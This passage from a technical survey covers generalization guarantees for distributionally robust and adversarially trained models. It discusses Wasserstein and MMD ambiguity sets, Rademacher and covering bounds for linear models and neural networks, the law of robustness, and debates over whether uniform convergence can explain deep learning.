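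The sampling error now has the same form as the adversary's gain. If the adversary can move data arbitrarily far and the loss reaches its steepest slope far away, as the hinge loss does, then $R_\rho(P_n,f)=R(P_n,f)+\rho\|f\|_{\mathrm{Lip}}$, and $\rho=\sqrt{\tau t/n}$ is large enough to guarantee the bound for one model. If the adversary can't always use the steepest slope, the radius has to grow. In Gao's example, a newsvendor predicts demand from data and pays $h$ for each unsold copy and $b$ for each missing one. Demand can rise without limit but can't fall below zero. Multiplying the radius by $\max\{h,b\}/\min\{h,b\}$, which is 5 for costs of 1 and 5, restores the guarantee.

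### Extending the guarantee to a class

A union bound over a cover of the parameters at scale $1/n$ makes the guarantee uniform. The radius becomes

$$\rho_n=\sqrt{\frac{\tau\,(t+\ln N(1/n))}n},$$

and with probability at least $1-1/n-e^{-t}$, every $f$ in $F$ satisfies $R(P,f)\le R_{\rho_n}(P_n,f)+\varepsilon_n$ with $\varepsilon_n$ of order $1/n$. For ten parameters in the unit ball, $D=1$, $t=3$ and a million examples, $\ln N(1/n)$ is at most 145 and the radius is 0.0086. Complexity control is back, but the data's dimension matters only through the number of parameters.

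For some classes Gao removes this dependence too, using a localised Rademacher complexity. Most versions keep only the functions with small variance, but Gao keeps those with small slope. Let $\psi(r)$ bound the complexity of the functions $cf$ with $f$ in $F$, $0\le c\le1$ and $\|cf\|_{\mathrm{Lip}}^2\le r$, and let $r_\star$ solve $\psi(r)=r$. (The theorem also requires that $\psi(r)/\sqrt r$ never increases.) A radius of

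$$\rho_n=2\sqrt{\frac{\tau t}n}+\sqrt{4r_\star+\frac2n}$$

is then enough, with a remainder of $4r_\star+2/n$. For linear predictors with inputs of length at most 1, the weight vectors with $\|\theta\|^2\le r$ have complexity at most $\sqrt{r/n}$, so $r_\star=1/n$ in any dimension.

Gao's corollary for 1-Lipschitz losses of such predictors has slightly larger constants. With a million examples and 95% confidence, it bounds the gap between risk and sample loss by $0.0115\,\|\theta\|$ plus 0.000006. The Rademacher bound for all $\|\theta\|\le1$ is 0.0032, so Gao's is tighter only when $\|\theta\|$ is below about 0.28. Gao's bound also allows unbounded losses.

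The bound on excess risk has an unusual form. Let $f_P$ be the model in $F$ with the smallest nominal risk. Since $\hat f$ has the smallest robust risk on the sample,

$$R(P,\hat f)-R(P,f_P)\le\rho_n\|f_P\|_{\mathrm{Lip}}+\big[R(P_n,f_P)-R(P,f_P)\big]+\varepsilon_n.$$

The complexity of $F$ determines $\rho_n$, but the only slope it multiplies is that of the best model.

### Zeng and Lam's argument

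Zeng and Lam (2021), in *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, go further and remove $F$ from the radius as well. Suppose the ball around $P_n$ contains $P$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}R(P,\hat f)&\le R_\rho(P_n,\hat f)\\&\le R_\rho(P_n,f_P)\\&=R(P,f_P)+\big[R_\rho(P_n,f_P)-R(P,f_P)\big].\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because $P$ is in the ball, and the second because $\hat f$ minimises the robust risk on the sample. The excess risk is therefore at most the bracket in the last line, which involves no model except $f_P$. The same derivation for ERM would need a bound on the uniform deviation over $F$ in the first line. The probability that the excess risk exceeds $\varepsilon$ is at most the probability that the ball misses $P$ plus the probability, given that the ball contains $P$, that the bracket exceeds $\varepsilon$.

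Every distribution in a Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$ that contains $P$ is within $2\rho$ of $P$, so the excess risk is at most $2\rho\|f_P\|_{\mathrm{Lip}}$. This can be a large improvement over ERM. For example, if the class contains all 0–1 functions on $[0,1]$, ERM may return a function that memorises the sample and has risk 1. Here $f_P$ is the zero function, whose Lipschitz constant is 0, so the theorem gives the robust learner an excess risk of 0. At any positive radius, the adversary can move a little mass to any point where the loss is 1. Every other function therefore has a positive worst-case risk, and the robust learner returns the zero function.

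The drawback is the size of the radius. For $d=20$ and a million examples, the bound is about $\|f_P\|_{\mathrm{Lip}}$, up to constants. If the losses lie in $[0,1]$ and $f_P$ has slope 1, this bound is vacuous. By comparison, ERM over the linear predictors above, with the ramp loss, has an excess risk of at most 0.0047. Zeng and Lam note that their argument still uses a uniform bound, but over the test functions that define the distance instead of over $F$.

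The theorem's conclusion can also fail at a smaller radius if $F$ is unrestricted. Let $P$ be uniform on the 20-dimensional cube, and let $F$ contain the constant loss 0.1 and, for every set $S$ of a million points, the distance to the nearest point of $S$. Each distance function has risk at least 0.239, so the constant loss is best, and its slope is 0. But the sample, which has a million points, is one of the sets $S$. Its distance function is zero on the sample, so its robust risk there is at most the radius $\rho$. When $\rho < 0.1$, the robust learner therefore picks a distance function, with excess risk of at least 0.13. Gao's radius of order $1/\sqrt n$ avoids this failure only by limiting the class, and the class here has 20 million parameters.

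### Choosing a cheaper distance

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance between distributions with fewer test functions. It is the largest difference between two distributions' averages over functions of norm at most 1 in a space that a kernel, a measure of similarity between points, defines. If the kernel never exceeds 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ a radius of

$$\frac{1+\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt n}$$

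is enough for the ball to contain $P$, in any dimension. The test functions behave like linear predictors with bounded weights and inputs, which is why their uniform deviation is so small. For a million examples and 95% confidence the radius is 0.0034, and the excess risk is at most 0.0069 times the kernel norm of $f_P$.

This requires $f_P$ to lie in the kernel's function space, which is a strong condition. For the widely used Gaussian kernel, the space contains no non-zero polynomial on a region with interior, and therefore no quadratic loss. Zeng and Lam extend the theorem by approximating $f_P$ within the space. For smooth losses in one dimension, the resulting error shrinks like $(\ln n)^{-1/16}$, which falls only from 0.89 to 0.85 as the number of examples grows from a thousand to a million.

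For the $k=2$ divergence, a ball around $P_n$ can contain $P$ only if $P$ has finite support. With $m$ support points, the excess risk is of order $\|f_P\|_\infty\sqrt{m/n}$. ERM does as well without robustness, because the uniform deviation over all functions with values in $[0,M]$ on $m$ points is on average at most $\frac12M\sqrt{m/n}$. The theorem also requires at least $10^6m^2/(p_{\min}^3\delta^2)$ examples, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest probability of any support point. For ten equally likely points and $\delta=0.05$, that is $4\times10^{13}$ examples.

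| Ball | Functions whose averages the ball must control | Bound on excess risk, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein, $d>2$ | all with Lipschitz constant 1 | $\|f_P\|_{\mathrm{Lip}}\,n^{-1/d}$ |
| MMD | all with kernel norm 1 | (kernel norm of $f_P$) $\times\,n^{-1/2}$ |
| $k=2$ divergence, $m$ points | all with variance 1 | $\|f_P\|_\infty\sqrt{m/n}$ |

Zeng and Lam tested MMD balls on the loss $\frac12\|\theta-v\|^2+\langle z,\theta-v\rangle$, with a known vector $v$ in five dimensions and each coordinate of $z$ uniform between $-100$ and $100$. With 200 examples, the robust learner's excess risk was below $10^{-20}$, while ERM's was around 10. At $\theta=v$ the loss is zero for every $z$, so $f_P$ has norm zero, which is the theorem's best case. They also chose the radius that performed best. The experiment shows that the advantage can be large, but it doesn't measure how often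 the advantage arises.

### Exact guarantees through the dual

Gao's inequality has a remainder $\varepsilon_n$, so the robust risk on the sample is only approximately an upper bound on the true risk. *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, 2023) removes the remainder with a radius still of order $1/\sqrt n$.

Duality explains how this is possible. Suppose that the best price on the sample is at least $\lambda_{\mathrm{low}}>0$ for every model, and that for every $f$ in $F$ and every $\lambda\ge\lambda_{\mathrm{low}}$,

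$$E_P[f_\lambda]-E_{P_n}[f_\lambda]\le\lambda s.$$

If $\hat\lambda$ is the best price for $f$ on the sample, then

$$R_\rho(P_n,f)=\hat\lambda\rho^p+E_{P_n}[f_{\hat\lambda}]\ge\hat\lambda(\rho^p-s)+E_P[f_{\hat\lambda}].$$

By duality, the right-hand side is at least the robust risk under $P$ with budget $\rho^p-s$, and so at least $R(P,f)$ whenever $\rho^p\ge s$. The sampling error uses up part of the adversary's budget, so it doesn't appear as a separate term.

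If the uniform deviation of the transformed losses is at most $\kappa/\sqrt n$, we can take $s=\kappa/(\lambda_{\mathrm{low}}\sqrt n)$. For $p=2$, if the losses have non-zero gradients, the optimal dual multiplier grows like $1/\rho$ at small radii, so $s$ is of order $\rho/\sqrt n$. The condition $\rho^2\ge s$ then requires $\rho$ to be at least of order $1/\sqrt n$.

Azizian and colleagues also allow the radius to stay fixed. Their theorem gives a $\rho_n$ of order $1/\sqrt n$ such that the robust risk on the sample is at least $R(Q,f)$ for every $Q$ with $W_2(P,Q)^2\le\rho(\rho-\rho_n)$. At $\rho=10\rho_n$, this covers shifts of up to about 95% of the radius. The theorem also limits the radius to about half of a critical radius. Beyond the critical radius, the adversary can move all the mass to the worst points of some loss, and the robust risk of that loss is then its maximum, whatever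 the data are.

Their theorem assumes smooth losses, the squared Euclidean distance and a growth condition near each loss's maximum, though a variant with a less explicit upper limit on the radius drops the growth condition. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) requires only continuous losses, a compact data space and class, and a finite entropy integral, so it covers the hinge loss and neural networks with kinks. Le and Malick measure the radius by the transport cost, so for a squared distance their minimum radius of order $1/\sqrt n$ is a lower limit on $\rho^2$. The minimum $\rho$ is therefore of order $n^{-1/4}$, which for a million examples is 0.032 instead of 0.001, ignoring constants.

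Le and Malick also give explicit constants, which show where the complexity of $F$ has gone. The radius must exceed $\alpha/\sqrt n$ with

$$\alpha=48\Big(\|F\|_\infty+\frac1{\lambda_{\mathrm{low}}}\Big)\Big(C(F)+\frac2{\lambda_{\mathrm{low}}}\Big)+\frac{2\|F\|_\infty}{\lambda_{\mathrm{low}}}\sqrt{2\ln\frac2\delta},$$

where $\|F\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute loss in the class. Take the ten-parameter class with $C(F)=4.5$, let the losses, slopes and data diameter be at most 1, and let $p=1$ and $\delta=0.05$. The price can't exceed the slope, so the most favourable value of $\lambda_{\mathrm{low}}$ is 1, which gives $\alpha=629$. The theorem's condition on the sample size then requires at least 18 million examples, and at that size the smallest permitted radius is 0.15.

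An exact guarantee also needs every loss in the class to vary with the data. A constant loss attains its maximum everywhere, so its critical radius is zero and the theorem doesn't apply to any class that contains one. Linear classifiers with the hinge loss have this problem at $\theta=0$, where the loss is always 1. For linear models, Le and Malick follow earlier work in keeping $\theta$ away from zero. The same restriction can remove Gao's remainder. If $\|\theta\|\ge a$, the remainder is at most $(\varepsilon_n/a)\|\theta\|$, so adding $\varepsilon_n/a$ to the radius covers it.

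### Risk on one particular shifted distribution

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, bound the excess risk on a single target distribution $Q$ for ordinary and robust training with the Wasserstein distance of order 1. They assume losses in $[0,M]$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ and data in a space of finite diameter. For ERM, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for all $Q$,

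$$R(Q,\hat f)-R(Q,f_Q)\le L\,W(P,Q)+G+\frac{24\,C(F)}{\sqrt n}+2M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $G=R(P,f_P)-R(Q,f_Q)$ is the difference between the smallest risks on the two distributions. It is negative if the target is a harder problem than the source.

For the robust learner the corresponding bound is

$$L\max\{W(P,Q)-\rho,0\}+\big[R_\rho(P,f_P)-R(P,f_P)\big]+G+\frac{48\,C(F)+72\,L\,\mathrm{diam}}{\sqrt n}+2M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

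The first term is the distance from $Q$ to the ball around $P$, multiplied by $L$. The second is the penalty for robustness, the amount an adversary can add to the loss of $f_P$. Raising $\rho$ lowers the first term and raises the second.

The penalty grows at a rate of at most $L$, so increasing the radius up to $W(P,Q)$ never raises the sum of the two terms. Beyond $W(P,Q)$, the first term is zero and only the penalty changes, so the best radius for the bound is the size of the shift. How much this radius improves the bound depends on $f_P$. If the adversary can use the full slope $L$ on $f_P$, the penalty is $L\rho$ and the two terms add up to $L\,W(P,Q)$, the same as for ERM.

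In an example from Li and colleagues, the loss is $|1-xz|$, the learner chooses $x$ between 0 and 1, every training example is $z=1$, and every target example is $z=a$. ERM chooses $x=1$, and so does the robust learner for every radius $\rho$ below 1, so they have the same excess risk. At $a=2$ this risk is 1, and without their statistical terms, the ERM bound and the robust bound at $\rho=0.5$ are also 1. At $a=1.2$ the excess risk and the ERM bound are both 0.2, while the robust bound at the same radius is 0.5.

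The bound can also fail to reflect a benefit of robustness. In the earlier class with the two losses $z$ and 0.01, if every training example is 0 and every target example is 0.1, ERM picks the loss $z$ and has an excess risk of 0.09. With $\rho=0.1$, the robust learner picks the constant loss and has no excess risk, but its bound is still 0.09 because the penalty term uses $f_P$, which is the loss $z$. The proof works with any fixed comparison model in place of $f_P$. With the best robust model, the bound is $L\max\{W(P,Q)-\rho,0\}+\inf_fR_\rho(P,f)-R(Q,f_Q)$ plus the statistical terms, and the first three terms add up to 0 in this example.

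Li and colleagues compare this with robust satisficing, which has no radius. Of the models whose sample loss is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, it selects the one that minimises the rate at which the average loss can rise above that level per unit of Wasserstein distance. In their example it selects $x=1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, its excess risk is 0 at $a=2$, where ERM's is 1, but 0.25 at $a=0.5$, where ERM's is 0.

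The entropy integral $C(F)$ in the ERM bound comes from chaining over the ordinary losses. The robust bound uses Lee and Raginsky's joint cover of losses and prices, which doubles the coefficient of $C(F)$ and adds $48\,L\,\mathrm{diam}/\sqrt n$. The remaining $24\,L\,\mathrm{diam}/\sqrt n$ comes from covering the prices again for $f_P$ alone. Applying Hoeffding's inequality at the best price for $f_P$ under $P$ would avoid this last term.

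For the ten-parameter class with $L=M=\mathrm{diam}=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and a million examples, the statistical terms are 0.11 for ERM and 0.29 for the robust learner. Robustness therefore improves the guarantee only if it lowers the sum of the shift and penalty terms by more than 0.18. That sum can fall by at most $L\,W(P,Q)$, so at this sample size the robust bound is larger whenever $W(P,Q)<0.18$.

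## How tight are the bounds for linear models and neural networks?

The ten-parameter classes in the earlier examples already needed around a million samples for a useful bound. Image classifiers can have millions of weights and only tens of thousands of training images. Engineers usually make them robust by adversarial training, where the ambiguity set contains every distribution reachable by moving each input by at most $r$ and keeping its label.

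Adversarial training often succeeds on the training data and fails on new data. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, cite a network that classified 96% of the attacked training images correctly but only 47% of the attacked test images. The images came from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour photographs for training.

### The exact loss for linear models

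Let the label $y$ be $\pm1$ and the predictor $\langle\theta,x\rangle$, and let the adversary change each of the $d$ coordinates of $x$ by at most $r$. The adversary reduces the margin $y\langle\theta,x\rangle$ most by moving every coordinate against the sign of its weight, and the worst margin is

$$y\langle\theta,x\rangle-r\|\theta\|_1,$$

where $\|\theta\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. If the loss falls as the margin rises, the robust loss is the ordinary loss at this smaller margin.

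The reduction is the same for every example, so the empirical Rademacher complexity of the worst margins is

$$E\sup_\theta\Big[\Big\langle\theta,\frac1n\sum_i\tau_iy_ix_i\Big\rangle-r\|\theta\|_1\,\frac1n\sum_i\tau_i\Big].$$

The second term raises the supremum only when the signs have a negative sum. The average of $\max\{0,-\sum\tau_i\}/n$ is about $0.4/\sqrt n$, so the adversary adds at most $0.4\,rB/\sqrt n$, where $B$ is the largest $\|\theta\|_1$ in the class. If the class is a norm ball, the robust complexity is also at least $0.4\,rB/\sqrt n$, because whenever the sum is negative we can choose the signs of a $\theta$ with $\|\theta\|_1=B$ so that the first term is non-negative. Yin and colleagues prove both bounds with less precise constants, and show that the robust complexity is never smaller than the ordinary one.

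The dimension $d$ enters through $B$, which is $a\sqrt d$ if the Euclidean length of $\theta$ is at most $a$, and $a$ if $\|\theta\|_1\le a$. With $a=1$, $r=0.1$, $n=10{,}000$ and $d=784$ pixels, the adversary adds at most 0.011 in the first case and 0.0004 in the second.

The ordinary complexity can also grow with $\sqrt d$, since images with more pixels of the same brightness are longer vectors. Yin and colleagues resampled images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, to 196, 784 and 3,136 pixels, and removed this effect by rescaling the pixel values to keep each image's length the same. They trained linear classifiers on 1,000 of the images, and the gap between training and test error under attack grew with the number of pixels. At $r=0.1$ the longest possible change to an image is 1.4, 2.8 and 5.6 at the three sizes. A penalty on $\|\theta\|_1$ reduced the gap, as the formula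 predicts.

If a different norm limits the adversary's change, the dual norm of $\theta$ replaces $\|\theta\|_1$. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, so if the change has Euclidean length at most $r$ and the weights have length at most $a$, the extra term is $0.4\,ra/\sqrt n$ in any dimension. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) shows when the extra term depends on the dimension for attacks in every $\ell_p$ norm.

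### Finitely many changes

If the adversary has only $k$ options for each input, pattern counting still works for 0–1 losses. The predictions on the $kn$ possible inputs determine the robust losses on $n$ examples, so the two-sample bound holds with $m(2kn)$ patterns in place of $m(2n)$. For VC dimension 10, a million examples and $\delta=0.05$, allowing a thousand options per input raises the bound on the uniform deviation only from 0.033 to 0.041.

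Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2018), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning*, study a learner who may choose at random among several classifiers. The robust loss is then the largest of $k$ averages of 0–1 losses, which can take many values, so counting patterns no longer works directly. They bound the Rademacher complexity of such maxima and obtain a sample size of order

$$\frac{d\,k\ln k+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

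for classes of VC dimension $d$. An earlier bound was of order $\ln(N/\delta)/\varepsilon^4$ and covered only finite classes with $N$ members. Neither count covers a full ball of inputs, because it contains infinitely many points.

### Why layer-by-layer proofs stall

A feedforward network alternates linear maps $W_1,\dots,W_l$ with a fixed function such as the ReLU, $\max\{t,0\}$. The usual proof bounds the network's complexity one layer at a time, starting from the last. The last layer is a linear function of the features that the earlier layers compute from the sample, so its complexity is at most its weight norm times the complexity of those features. Repeating this for every layer gives a bound that depends on the product of the weight norms but not on the width of the layers.

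The recursion fails with an adversary because the worst input depends on all the layers at once. Suppose the first layer turns a number $x$ into the features $\max\{x,0\}$ and $\max\{-x,0\}$, and the last layer outputs one of them. To reduce the output, the adversary moves a positive $x$ to the left if the last layer picks the first feature, and a negative $x$ to the right if it picks the second. The next step of the proof therefore has no fixed set of features to work with. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* that the same dependence blocks the standard proofs that cover one layer's outputs after another. Earlier work either stopped at two layers or replaced the robust loss with a simpler one and so did not bound the robust gap itself.

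Their solution applies the comparison lemma to one example at a time. The robust losses of two networks differ by no more than their ordinary losses do at the input that is worst for the network with the larger robust loss. The argument doesn't require locating that input.

They then cover the weight matrices instead of the features. Suppose that the inputs have length at most $b$, the adversary may move them a Euclidean distance $r$, and the Frobenius norm of $W_j$ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is at most $M_j$. Changing $W_j$ by $u$ then changes the output at every reachable input by at most

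$$(b+r)\,u\,\frac{M_1\cdots M_l}{M_j}.$$

A cover of the weights is therefore a cover of the robust losses. For two classes and a 1-Lipschitz loss, chaining bounds the complexity by

$$\frac{24}{\sqrt n}\,(b+r)\,M_1\cdots M_l\,\sqrt{S\ln(3l)},$$

where $S$ is the number of weights. If the adversary may instead change every coordinate by $r$, the bound has an extra factor of $\sqrt d$. Yin and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $r\sqrt{d/n}$ times the product of the layers' norms, so some such factor is unavoidable.

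With five layers, a million weights, 50,000 examples, $b+r=1$ and a norm product of 1, the upper bound is 177. Xiao and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $(b+r)M_1\cdots M_l/\sqrt n$ for some activation function and dataset, which is 0.0045 for the same numbers. They leave open how much of the upper bound's dependence on width and depth is necessary. For ordinary losses, the best bounds of this type don't depend on the width.

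### Counting parameters exactly

Sup-norm covers of networks lead to a similar parameter count. Deng and colleagues derive how fast these covers must grow for networks with ReLU units and bounded parameters. Multiplying the weights into a hidden unit by a positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged, so each hidden unit makes one parameter redundant. With $S$ parameters, now including the constant terms, and $H$ hidden units, $N(u)$ is of order $u^{-(S-H)}$, and a matching lower bound shows that no smaller exponent is possible. Reordering the units within a layer also leaves the function unchanged, which reduces the upper bound by a constant factor.

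By the comparison lemma, the same cover works for adversarial training at every attack size, so the excess robust risk is at most of order $\sqrt{(S-H)/n}$, up to logarithms. For a million weights and 50,000 examples, $\sqrt{S/n}$ is about 4.5, while the largest possible loss is 1. Subtracting the $H$ redundant parameters hardly changes this. A network with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 800 and 400 units has 948,801 parameters, of which 1,200 are redundant, and subtracting them lowers the square root from 4.356 to 4.353.

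The constants loosen the bound further. For that network, with parameters between $-1$ and 1, inputs in $[0,1]$ and a 1-Lipschitz loss in $[0,1]$, the bound on the expected excess risk is about 1,270. It falls below 1 only with more than 80 billion examples.

Yet some dependence on the parameter count is unavoidable in the worst case. Deng and colleagues show that in regression with normal noise of variance $s^2$, no method can have a worst-case squared error below about $s^2(S-H)/n$ as $n$ grows and the architecture stays fixed. The parameter count therefore gives the right order for the worst-case error when there are many more examples than parameters. But this limit applies to the hardest possible network, and we can conclude little from it about networks with more weights than examples.

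### The law of robustness

Using a smaller network to improve the bound can make it harder to fit noisy data smoothly. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Selke proved a "law of robustness" in 2021. As More and colleagues summarise it, a model needs on the order of $nd$ parameters or more to fit noisy data closely with a bounded Lipschitz constant, for a broad family of input distributions. Fitting the data without bounding the Lipschitz constant takes far fewer parameters.

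CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so $nd$ is about 154 million. At $S=nd$, the ratio $\sqrt{S/n}$ equals $\sqrt d$, which is about 55. Parameter-counting bounds are therefore vacuous at every size for which the law of robustness allows a smooth fit to noisy labels.

More and colleagues show that some of this gap is real. Let $f$ be an $L$-Lipschitz predictor with squared loss, let $\hat R$ be its ordinary loss on the sample, and let $s^2$ be the noise in the labels, which no predictor can remove. An adversary who moves inputs by at most $r$ changes predictions by at most $Lr$, so the robust loss on the sample is at most $(\sqrt{\hat R}+Lr)^2$. The true robust risk is at least $s^2$, and hence

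$$\text{robust gap}\ \ge\ s^2-\big(\sqrt{\hat R}+Lr\big)^2.$$

If $s^2=0.25$, the fit is perfect and $Lr=0.1$, the gap is at least 0.24. No better theorem could bring a valid bound below that.

They then use the Rademacher bound to derive a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. If the robust gap is large, the robust losses must have a large complexity, and the contraction argument described earlier shows that this complexity is at most eight times that of the Lipschitz predictors. Predictors that fit the noise must therefore have a Lipschitz constant $L$ of order at least $n^{1/d}$, the same order as without an adversary. When they consider only functions with small robust loss, the bound on $L$ also depends on the size of the attack.

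### A bound beside an experiment

For reweighting, Duchi and Namkoong report an experiment that can be compared with their theorem. They replaced some of the 60,000 handwritten digits in MNIST with typed digits and trained a linear classifier on 4,509 features from a small neural network. The classifier has 45,090 parameters across the ten classes. Training did not use information about which digits were typed. The robust version used the $k=2$ divergence with $\rho=50$.

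A subpopulation that makes up a share $\alpha$ of the training data has divergence $(1/\alpha-1)/2$ from the whole, so we can calculate which of the typed populations the ball contains.

| Typed share in training | Radius that includes typed digits | ERM error on typed digits | Robust error on typed digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 17.35% | 16.78% |
| 0.1% | 499.5 | 12.14% | 10.40% |
| 1% | 49.5 | 6.01% | 5.18% |
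| 1.67% | 29.5 | 5.07% | 3.82% |
| 10% | 4.5 | 2.10% | 0.61% |

The ball with $\rho=50$ only just includes the typed digits when they make up 1% of the training data. Robust training helped most when they made up 10%, where it removed more than two thirds of the errors. It raised the error on handwritten digits by at most 0.2 percentage points. It reduced the error even when the typed digits lay outside the ball, though not for every digit. With no typed examples in training, it raised the error on typed sixes from 35.6% to 38.4%.

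With these numbers, the theorem that gave the slow rates for $k<2$ bounds the excess robust risk by about 50,800 times the upper limit on the loss. For a single model fixed in advance, the corresponding bound is 46 times that limit, mostly because a ball of radius 50 makes the factor $c^2$ equal to 101. Covering the 45,090 parameters multiplies this bound by about 1,100. The full bound would fall to the loss limit at about $5\times10^{14}$ examples. Strictly, the theorem does not apply here, because the network that produced the features was trained on the same images.

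A test set gives a much more precise estimate of one trained model's error. By Hoeffding's inequality, 10,000 fresh typed digits are enough to estimate its error on typed digits to within 0.014.

### Can any uniform bound explain trained networks?

Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter (2019), in *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning*, showed that a bound can be loose even when the class contains only the models that training tends to produce.

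In their linear example, each input has a signal part, which is $y$ times a fixed vector of length $2/\sqrt n$, and a noise part, which has $D$ independent normal coordinates of variance $32/D$. The squared length of the noise part is therefore close to 32. With, for instance, 1,000 examples and a million noise coordinates, one gradient step from zero produces the classifier $\theta=\sum_iy_ix_i$.

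- On a fresh input, the signal contributes 4 to the margin, and the noise adds a random amount with standard deviation 1. The classifier errs on about 0.004% of inputs.
- On a training input, the example's own noise adds 32, so the margin is about 36 and the training error is zero.
- If one reverses the noise part of every training input and keeps the labels, the margins become about $4-32=-28$, and the classifier gets every one of these examples wrong.

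Reversing the noise gives a sample that is exactly as likely as the original. So for almost every sample, training on the reversed version would produce a model with a true error of 0.004% but an error of 100% on the original sample. Any class that contains the models training typically produces therefore has a uniform deviation close to 1, even though each of these models generalises almost perfectly.

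Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in ReLU networks trained to separate two concentric spheres. They also observed that several published norm-based bounds grew with the number of training images, because the weights grew.

For robust risk, the large deviation in the linear example is no illusion. The length of $\theta$ is about 190, so an adversary who moves each input by a distance of 0.1, less than 2% of its length, lowers every margin by 19. Training margins stay positive at about 17, but margins on fresh inputs fall to about $-15$. The robust error is zero on the training set and 100% on new data. (The classifier comes from ordinary training; a robust learner might have avoided it.)

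Researchers who responded to the example accepted it but changed which quantity has to converge uniformly. In the example the sample error is higher than the true error, whereas the risk for a learner is that it is lower. A one-sided bound could therefore be small, but symmetrisation can't provide one, because it bounds deviations in both directions by the same complexity.

*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Jeffrey Negrea, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy, 2020) compares the trained model with a simpler surrogate from a class that does converge uniformly. In the linear example, the surrogate can be the trained classifier without its weights on the noise. This surrogate makes no errors and disagrees with the trained classifier on only 0.004% of fresh inputs.

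In *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, Lijia Zhou, Danica Sutherland and Nathan Srebro (2020) studied a noisy regression problem in which the risk of the smallest weight vector that fits the data perfectly approaches the optimum. They proved that no two-sided uniform bound can show this, even for a class that depends on the algorithm and the distribution, but argued that a bound restricted to weight vectors with zero sample error can show it.

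A second line of reply gives up equal treatment of the models. If one assigns each model in a countable class a weight $\pi(f)$ before seeing the data, with weights that sum to at most 1, the union bound gives with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $f$ at once,

$$R(P,f)\le R(P_n,f)+M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\pi(f))+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

A network that can be described in 10,000 bits, using a code chosen beforehand, has $\ln(1/\pi(f))=6{,}931$. With 50,000 examples and $M=1$, the last term is 0.26, however many weights the network has. The same formula holds for adversarial training at a fixed attack size, since the robust loss of a fixed model is also an average of independent terms. It doesn't hold for reweighting without modification.

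In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Andrew Gordon Wilson (2025) argued that bounds of this type, some of them decades old, already account for large networks that fit their training data perfectly. But in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Michael Gastpar and colleagues (2024) proved that when a model has many more parameters than training examples, no bound computed only from the training set and the trained model can be tight for every distribution and algorithm.

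The covering bounds of 2026 are still uniform over all settings of the weights. Deng and colleagues suggest that these bounds could be tightened for very large networks by also treating networks that agree on a finite sample as equal. This would not work for adversarial training, where covers on the sample fail.
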